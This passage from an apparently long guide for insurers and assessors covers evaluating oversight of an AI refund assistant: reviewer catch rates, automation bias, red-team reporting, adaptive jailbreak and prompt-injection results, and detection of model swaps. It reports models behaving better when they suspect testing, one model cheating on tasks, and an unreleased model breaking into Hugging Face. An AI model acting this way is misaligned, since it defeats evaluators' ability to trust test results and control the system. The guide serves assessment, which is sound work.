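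If the assistant escalates 70 of 100 planted hard cases, the trigger's measured catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 78 per cent. Suppose a sample shows that 3,000 of the 4,000 conversations it passes to staff each month needed a person. There would then be about 4,290 hard cases a month (3,000 / 0.70), of which the trigger would miss about 1,290. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 850 to 2,000. These estimates assume that the planted cases resemble real ones.

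### Whether the staff have enough time

An assessor can check the staffing with simple arithmetic. If a proper review takes six minutes and an employee has 130 working hours a month:

4,000 × 6 minutes = 400 hours

400 / 130 ≈ 3.1 reviewers

At six minutes per case, three reviewers would fall ten hours short each month and leave about 100 cases unreviewed. A single reviewer would finish 1,300 cases and leave 2,700. To get through all 4,000, that person would have only 130 × 60 / 4,000 = 1.95 minutes per case to read the conversation, look up the order, check the policy and record a decision.

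The assessor can get the number of cases from the log and the staff hours from the rota or payroll, then find the handling time by watching a few reviewers or working through 20 cases. Six minutes per case is not excessive. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

Fixing the trigger also gives reviewers more work. If it caught all 4,290 hard cases and still sent 1,000 easy ones, the queue would take about 530 hours a month to review, which is work for four reviewers. If a deployer improves its trigger without hiring anyone, some hard cases that the trigger used to miss may instead sit unreviewed in the queue.

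### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Timing records can show that a review was too short to be real. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A program, which was not an LLM, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors employed by Cigna then signed denials for the claims that didn't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

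According to the documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours if each claim had taken six minutes. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records. So the cases reached qualified people who had the authority to decide but lacked the information to decide well.

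Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It wrote that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When members of its health plans later sued, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. Cigna did not explain the 1.2-second average or answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

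Counting complaints would not have revealed the problem, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. One patient who appealed, a physician, waited seven months after a 350-dollar blood test before an outside reviewer found it medically necessary.

The timing evidence existed because Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards on how many cases they had cleared. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors objected that they could not handle these cases well in four minutes. An assessor should ask for any such productivity reports, including targets.

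Average review times can mislead, though. Nine cases approved in five seconds each and one left open for an hour over lunch average about six minutes. The assessor should ask for the time spent on each case and count those decided faster than anyone could read them. A short time is stronger evidence of a poor review than a long time is of a good one, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case and still miss the error.

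### Do reviewers catch errors?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee such output. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so a company or agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token signature. Fourteen stress human discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defines it precisely.

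Green found that most research contradicts the assumption, shared by all three approaches, that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He argues that oversight rules can therefore make faulty systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. He would require evidence that the proposed oversight works before an agency adopts the algorithm. Most of his evidence concerns predictions and risk scores, but more recent experiments have tested people with LLM output or imitations of it.

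In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures against tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers labelled the figures as AI suggestions but planted the errors themselves, based on mistakes LLMs had made in the same task. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the rules for what counted to recognise. A refund reviewer might similarly notice a 91-dollar refund on a 19-dollar order but miss that the policy excludes sale items.

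Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Still, an assessor should note whether a reviewer has to fill out a form to refuse a refund but can approve it with one click.

Training did not stop wrong AI advice from misleading a group of doctors in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against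 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because the lower score includes the three cases with sound advice and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

In another experiment, 359 people answered reasoning questions and could ask ChatGPT for help. Those who asked followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The same researchers then offered some of another 450 participants 20 cents per correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This raised the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost.

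Pay alone may do less. In a separate 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong, payment raised accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without AI reached 27 per cent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Instant feedback is hard to provide in a real review queue, except on planted cases, because nobody yet knows the right answers to the others.

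Some findings are more favourable to human review. *For the record* cites clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes falling from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people reviewed them, although omissions were harder to spot than wrong words. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw an LLM's arguments for both possible answers did better when its own guess was wrong, though not overall. A refund reviewer could likewise see the arguments for both refusing and paying.

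The choice of participants may explain part of why studies disagree about automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. A refund reviewer who knows the policy and is accountable for mistakes is closer to the experts.

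Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad AI advice, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed it in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated.

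Because these results differ so much, an underwriter cannot rely on a catch rate from the literature and needs one measured with the deployer's own reviewers and cases.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Deployers can easily report how often reviewers overrule the assistant. Suppose the retailer's reviewers overrule 80 of its 4,000 proposals a month, or 2 per cent. There are at least two possible explanations:

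- The assistant is wrong in 80 cases, and the reviewers catch them all.
- The assistant is wrong in 800 cases, and the reviewers catch one in ten. The other 720 errors go through.

The override rate is the same in both. A high rate can be just as hard to interpret. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who started from an AI draft in 58 per cent of 919 replies. In most of those, they kept no more than a tenth of the draft. They were clearly not accepting everything, but they may have been changing the tone instead of correcting mistakes.

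Planted errors can show whether a low override rate means that few proposals are wrong or that reviewers miss most of the wrong ones. A manager outside the review team adds 50 wrong proposals to the live queue over several weeks. If reviewers correct 45, their catch rate is 90 per cent (range about 79 to 96), and the low override rate suggests that few real proposals are wrong. If they correct five, the catch rate is 10 per cent (range about 4 to 21). Dividing the 80 real overrides by that 10 per cent gives an estimate of 800 wrong proposals a month, though the number could be anywhere from about 370 to 1,900. This assumes that all 80 overrides were justified.

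To check that assumption, the manager should also plant correct proposals that look odd. A reviewer who refuses every refund would catch all the planted errors but anger many customers. In a study by Beck and colleagues, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

The planted errors should include some that reviewers can catch only if they know the policy, since a test with only obvious typing mistakes would overstate how well they perform. The retailer can tell staff that it plants cases, but not which ones or when. The manager needs a list of the planted cases to reverse any payment that goes through.

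### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider must design the system for this and supply it in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do certain things. An assessor can test some of them much more easily than others:

| What people must be able to do | How far an assessor can test it |
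|---|---|
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Fully, by doing it on a planted case |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | Fully, by stopping a test copy and checking that it halts safely |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output | Partly, by asking reviewers to explain sample cases |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training records show that someone told them about it. Planted errors show whether they still accept wrong outputs |

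For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. An assessor can check the records for two confirmations, but the second person may have copied the first.

The article does not say what share of errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. It compares two ways of testing. A checklist can confirm that training took place and that a stop button exists, but an ineffective arrangement can pass it. Studies that measure whether overseers catch errors give better evidence, but they need specialists, their results may not carry over to other settings, and they may need repeating after a system update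 or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two.

These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's logging duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An underwriter can ask for planted errors before then, and also for systems the Act does not class as high-risk. For the refund assistant, 50 planted errors would take about five hours of reviewers' time, plus the time to write them.

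## Judging a red-team report

Planted cases measure how a system handles failures that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming also looks for failures that nobody has thought of yet, so the result depends heavily on who was looking and for how long. A red-team report can establish who tested which version of the system, what they tried, and what happened, but it can't establish that nothing else would have worked.

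### Who does the testing

A red team can include security specialists, who know how people have broken other systems, and domain specialists, who know what harm looks like in a particular business. For the fictional refund assistant, the domain specialist might be a former returns clerk who knows the excuses customers give. Software can also generate attacks, with one model writing attempts in bulk and another judging the replies. Some companies also recruit members of the public.

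The choice of testers affects what they find. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises on models from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Testers recruited from the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task and tended to stick to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder risks may have gone untested. Experts had more freedom, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. If the retailer invited the public to attack its assistant for an afternoon, testers might get it to produce many rude replies but never reach the payment tool.

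### What the report should contain

| What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Scope, including what nobody tested | The testers attacked the web chat and never opened the phone app |
| Version of the model, prompt and documents | The results describe a system that customers never used |
| Safeguards switched on | Nobody can tell whether the filter or the model stopped an attack |
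| Testers, their hours and their pay | Two days' work by a junior employee looks like a month's work by experts |
| Number of attempts, and what counts as one | One firm counts messages and another counts whole conversations |
| Success criterion | The testers counted forbidden payments but ignored forbidden promises |
| Raw transcripts | The assessor has to accept every verdict on trust |
| Fixes and retests | A weakness marked "resolved" still works |

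The reported success rate can change greatly depending on what testers count as a success. Suppose they hold 1,000 conversations with the refund assistant. Three end in a forbidden refund, and another 40 end in a promise of one. The success rate is 0.3 per cent if only payments count and 4.3 per cent if promises count too. Air Canada had to pay for a misleading answer from its chatbot, so an insurer should want promises to count.

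OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations covers some of the same items. Under this guidance, a claim about a safeguard should state the configuration tested, how the evaluators tried to draw out the behaviour, the software they used, and the budget or effort allowed.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, describes a human test in useful detail. The testers were 127 remote workers in the United States, who could refine their attacks as they went. Each attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, usually with a bounty of $510 on each. They succeeded in 36.2 per cent of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, 11.7 per cent against a retrained version, and 7.1 per cent against the retrained version with an output monitor. The last two setups differ only in the monitor, so a reader can see roughly how much it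 helped.

### How much the practice varies

The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined followed no common reporting standard. Developers published specific examples of harmful output in only three cases, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed the full cost. Some early work called red-teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, which made it hard to judge whether they had dealt with the problems.

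Research papers varied as much. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 of them by method and by the type of risk studied, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what resources an attacker has. They conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They don't dismiss it, though, because in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

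These exercises all took place before 2024, and developers have published more detailed tests since. The questions that Feffer and colleagues propose are still useful to an assessor. They cover what level of risk was set as acceptable before testing, whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, and who is responsible for each fix. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name the significant risks that the team knowingly left out, which would help an underwriter more than another page of successful defences.

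### The AI Security Institute's principles

The British government set up the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2023, and it has since studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, sets out five steps for developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. The steps concern safeguards against misuse, but a deployer could follow them too:

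1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. For the retailer, this might be that a customer with an ordinary account and a free weekend cannot obtain a refund that the policy forbids.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful behaviour by the system, some keep certain people out of it, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
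4. Plan regular reassessment, because people keep finding new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and share the reasoning with relevant third parties.

The first step improves on most red-team reports because it sets the claim before anyone sees the results. The weakness is that the developer writes the requirement, chooses much of the evidence and judges whether it is enough, while outsiders review. An underwriter can use the first four steps as they stand but should itself make the decision in the fifth.

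AISI expected to update the principles as the field advanced. Its follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The retailer's safety case could be short, stating which attacks matter, how often they succeeded, and the most they could cost in a month.

### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

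A fixed test set is a list of known attacks. It takes little effort to run after every change, and it shows whether an old weakness has come back. An adaptive tester reads each reply and uses it to plan the next attempt, as a determined customer would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads while doing a job. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but over 95 per cent of adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a contest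 with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including ones where fixed attacks had never worked.

The retailer shouldn't expect failure rates like these. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has a lot of computing power, and they tested each defence alone. Someone who wants a 200-dollar refund has fewer resources and may face several safeguards at once. But the original near-zero figures didn't reveal the weakness, and a deployer could quote such figures in good faith.

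More recent tests found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed test could have chosen a worse defence than average.

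*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes automated attacks that continue over several messages and succeed much more often than single-message attacks. An assessor should ask what share of the attempts ran over several messages, and whether the testers could see the replies and try again. If they could not, the exercise was a fixed test, even if the report calls it red teaming.

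### What a clean run proves

Suppose the refund assistant has a weakness that succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of red teams that made 1,000 attempts would miss it and could honestly report no successes. Other numbers of attempts give these results:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 weakness | Upper bound on the success rate after a clean run |
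|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column applies the same 3/n rule used for a clean sample of conversations. The resulting bound holds only for attacks like those the testers tried, so a thousand attempts in English give no bound for attacks in Spanish.

The attempts also have to differ from each other. If the testers had 50 ideas and worded each one 20 ways, and the wording made no difference, they ran only 50 independent trials rather than 1,000. The bound would then be about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Reading the transcripts is the only practical way to count the ideas.

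"Once in 1,000 tries" can also describe two different weaknesses. The same message might work one time in 1,000 because a model's replies vary, or one message in 1,000 might work nearly every time. A red team is equally likely to miss either one, but the second could cost the retailer far more. A customer who finds the message can reuse it and post it online. If 500 people each used it once for a $200 refund, the retailer would lose $100,000. The assessor should have someone repeat every successful attack, perhaps 20 times, to find out which kind it is.

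Retests need repeating for the same reason. If an attack originally worked one time in five, it has an 80 per cent chance of failing in a single retest even if nobody fixed anything. It takes 14 retests to bring the chance of it failing every time below 5 per cent (0.8^14 ≈ 4%). Some retests should use new wording, since a developer may have blocked only the exact message in the report.

### Testers whom the company chose and paid

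Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend withholding a model, because its employer wants to release it. External testers may be more willing to recommend it but often have no power to stop a release. All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. That is only weak evidence of bias, because the developers may have fixed the worst problems before release.

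How testers are paid can matter as much as who pays them. A consultant who charges a daily fee and hopes for more work next year has little reason to embarrass the client. A bounty for each success gives testers a strong incentive to keep trying, so their failure to break a safeguard is more informative, provided the bounty is large enough to attract skilled people.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how a company that judges its own red-teaming can partly make up for the lack of independence by comparing its work with outsiders'. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in-house at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.) In October it declared the goal met, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic set the goal,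 ran the comparison and judged the result, but the outsiders' findings gave it a harder standard to meet than its own previous work would have.

Independent testers also need enough time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get far less time to study new models before release. A report should state how many hours testers spent on the final version of the model, separately from the length of the contract.

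A deployer could also commission three red teams and show the underwriter only the most flattering report. To check for this, the assessor can ask for a list of every red-team exercise in the past year and compare it with the finance department's payments to testing firms. It is better for the underwriter to pick the tester, the deployer to pay, and the tester to send the report to both at once. The same questions apply to the adversarial tests behind a certificate such as AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents.

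If the testing has already happened, the assessor can repeat part of it. Suppose the report lists 1,000 attempts and 12 successes. The assessor draws 60 of the 988 recorded failures at random and reads the transcripts. If 5 per cent of the recorded failures were really successes, the chance of finding at least one among the 60 would be about 95 per cent. The assessor then reruns those 60 attacks and the 12 that worked. This is a good check on whether the testers recorded their results honestly. It adds little about attacks the testers never tried, so part of the budget should go to a few days of new attempts by someone else.

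### Results from different companies

Suppose the fictional retailer reports a 2 per cent success rate for attackers and a competitor reports 20 per cent. The competitor may still have the safer assistant if it hired better testers, let them try for longer or counted promises as successes. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own results may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did.

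The number of tries allowed can make a large difference by itself. *AgentRedBench* (2026) ran the same 215 scenarios against eight models acting as agents connected to business software. The attacker had up to five attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 1,017 cases, 64.8 per cent of them on the first attempt. The published figures imply these rates:

Five attempts: 1,017 / (215 × 8) ≈ 59%

One attempt: 0.648 × 1,017 / (215 × 8) ≈ 38%

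Successful attacks took an average of 1.07 attempts on Gemini 3 Flash and 2.41 on GPT-5.4. A test that allowed only one attempt would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look better relative to Gemini 3 Flash than a test that allowed five.

A shared test suite makes red-team results comparable by giving every company the same scenarios, number of attempts and success criterion. But once a suite is public, developers can train on it, and it may become another fixed test that systems pass without being safe. *AgentRedBench* partly avoids this because its attacker can revise an attempt after a failure. An underwriter could use a shared suite to compare applicants, but would need adaptive testing against each applicant's own policy to estimate losses, because no shared suite includes company-specific rules such as the retailer's rule on worn shoes.

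### Models that suspect a test

A red-team result may be too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models (situational awareness includes recognising a test). Monitoring a model in live use could reveal whether it behaves differently there, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

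A test can still be valid when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may act as usual anyway. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

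Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. But as cheema objects, the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

Whether the model suspects it is being tested can affect its own refusals, but not the retailer's fixed limit of 200 dollars or a filter that only scores text. To check the refusals, the assessor can plant attempts from ordinary customer accounts, with real orders and plausible complaints, and compare the results with those of the formal red-team test. If the assistant refused 98 of 100 attempts in the formal test but only 85 of 100 similar ones from ordinary accounts, the underwriter should use the 85 percent figure.

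### What frontier developers commit to

A deployer might respond by pointing to its model provider's safety framework, the document in which a leading AI company explains how it manages catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

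Commitments to outside testing of safeguards against misuse were among the weakest. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outsiders to verify that these safeguards were sufficient. Both left this verification to their own discretion, and each scored 25 per cent on that point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, provides for outside testing of safeguards if the company considers it necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. None set a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent, so testers would have had no agreed figure to test against.

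Some companies committed to outside audits. G42 promised annual audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that a red-team exercise took place, but not that the safeguards withstood it.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and companies may do more than they promise. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, but its examples for GPT-5 mostly concern what the model can do rather than whether the safeguards hold. The scores may also be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for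 sharing AI models, and OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model.

Even a framework with a perfect score would be of limited use to the retailer's insurer, because these documents deal with dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A provider could have outsiders test every safeguard against those dangers without testing how the refund assistant handles requests for money.

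## Confirming that the system tested is the system still running

A red-team report, like the results of every other test so far, describes the refund assistant as it was when it was tested. To show that the findings still apply, an assessor needs evidence that today's system matches the tested one, or a record of how the two differ.

### What can change unnoticed

| Part | Who can change it | What could go wrong at the fictional retailer |
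|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider, or a reseller in between | A new version agrees to more undeserved refunds |
| System prompt | The deployer | Someone shortens it and deletes the line about worn shoes |
| Filter threshold | The deployer or the filter's vendor | After complaints, it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and "I've made an exception for you" gets through |
| Document store | The deployer | The extended Christmas returns policy stays in the index until March |
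| Tools and permissions | The deployer | A manager raises the refund limit to 500 dollars for a sale and forgets to lower it |

Customers would see nothing on their screens to suggest that any of this had happened.

Providers can also alter the service without releasing a new version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists six ways to do this: running a smaller model at busy times, substituting a compressed copy of the advertised model, showing the model less of the conversation, changing the hidden prompt, reducing the amount of reasoning, and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Each saves the provider money, and Song considers each undetectable from the text alone if it happens rarely enough.

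A reseller between the retailer and the provider can also change the system. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) assumes that a reseller can read and alter requests and replies, switch models for some or all requests, and report a false model name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found the addresses of 17 unofficial resellers in 187 research papers, so even careful users buy from them. An underwriter can check the invoices to see whether the retailer pays the provider directly.

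### Changes in live products

Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the assistant Grok with an altered system prompt. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Deliberate improvements can also have side effects. Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier, for example, increased the number of requests blocked by mistake.

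Chauvin and colleagues also looked for changes that nobody had announced. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is an address where a provider serves one model.) They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a 12-month insurance policy is

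1 − e^(−0.86) ≈ 58%

The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks, which serves other developers' models, averaged 2.2 changes a year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years, so their rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year, which would mean a one-in-three chance of a change during the policy. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve.

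No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change was probably a trivial adjustment to how the software splits text into tokens, but the method was designed to ignore small shifts, so the count could also be too low.

### Pins, change records and hashes

Version pinning takes almost no effort. The deployer's software requests a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. The assessor compares the name in the configuration with the version in the log. The refund assistant's calls may go to different models, so each call needs its own pin. A pin still depends on the provider's promise not to change the model behind that name, and it does not cover the retailer's prompt, filter or documents.

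For those, the retailer can keep a change record showing what changed, when, who approved it and which tests the retailer repeated afterwards. Change records can have gaps, just as logs can, so the assessor should keep a copy of the configuration from the day of the test, compare it with today's, and look for an entry that explains each difference.

If the retailer doesn't want to hand over a copy of its prompt, the assessor can watch the retailer hash the prompt, the filter settings, the list of tools and limits, and each of the 400 policy pages, then take away only the hashes. A later mismatch shows which file changed, but not whether someone corrected a spelling mistake or changed 30 days to 60. Hashes taken only at the two visits also miss a change made and reversed in between. The software can reduce this gap by hashing its files whenever it loads them and adding the result to each log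 entry, although a dishonest retailer could still hash one file and run another.

### Repeat tests and data feeds

Repeat tests measure whether a change mattered. Suppose the assistant failed six of 300 planted cases in the original check, and the assessor plants 300 fresh cases of the same kinds every month. Nine failures in a later month could easily be chance. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the assessor would need to see about 15 failures to conclude that the assistant had become worse.

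Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of one, twelve independent tests have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger sample before anyone cancels a policy. With monthly tests, a harmful change goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, or about 100,000 conversations for this retailer.

A continuous data feed shortens the delay. Every night, the retailer could send the assessor the model version, the file hashes, and the numbers of blocked replies, escalations and refunds. The retailer's better filter blocks about 2,890 replies a month, or 96 a day. If a developer switched the filter from blocking replies to only recording them, the assessor would see the count fall to zero the next morning. The feed contains no conversations, so it reveals little private information. Its weakness is that the retailer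 produces the numbers, so the refund total should come directly from the payment company.

### Detecting a swapped model from outside

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a customer could detect that a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Much of their work concerned quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits and changes the answers only slightly. They assumed that the customer had a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

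- Asking the model what it is revealed at most its family and developer, not its size or whether it was quantised. A hidden instruction to claim another identity made the answers even less reliable.
- Classifiers trained on writing style had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy in earlier research. On quantised copies they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
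- Benchmarks barely distinguished the copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy 77.8.
- A statistical comparison of many short answers worked on a larger model, but failed once only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. On smaller models it rarely worked at all.
- Log probabilities, the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens, gave the strongest signal. They also vary slightly with hardware and software, and many providers withhold them.

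An exact comparison with a local copy doesn't work either. Even with random sampling switched off, outside services never exactly reproduced the local copy's answers across 100 questions. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an assessor should write new questions that resemble customers' messages.

An assessor can check a closed model against its own past behaviour, since nobody outside the provider has a genuine copy to compare it with. Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" every hour, request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The log probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers compare the average of 24 readings with the average of the previous 24. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's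 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternative methods.

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the reply text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts.

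These methods cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one. They work best as a low-effort way to decide when to plant the next 300 cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a single clean result gives little information about later months.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor in which a program runs without the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. For the refund assistant, attestation would work like this:

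1. The retailer gives the assessor the source code of the program that contains the filter and the refund limit. The assessor reviews the code, builds the program and notes its hash as the approved value.
2. When the program starts, the protected processor hashes the software it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
3. For each reply, the program hashes the customer's message together with the answer.
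4. The processor signs the measurement and the second hash with a key that the retailer cannot extract.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificate, compares the measurement with the approved value, and recomputes the hash of the message and answer.

If a developer had changed the filter's code, the measurement would no longer match in the last step.

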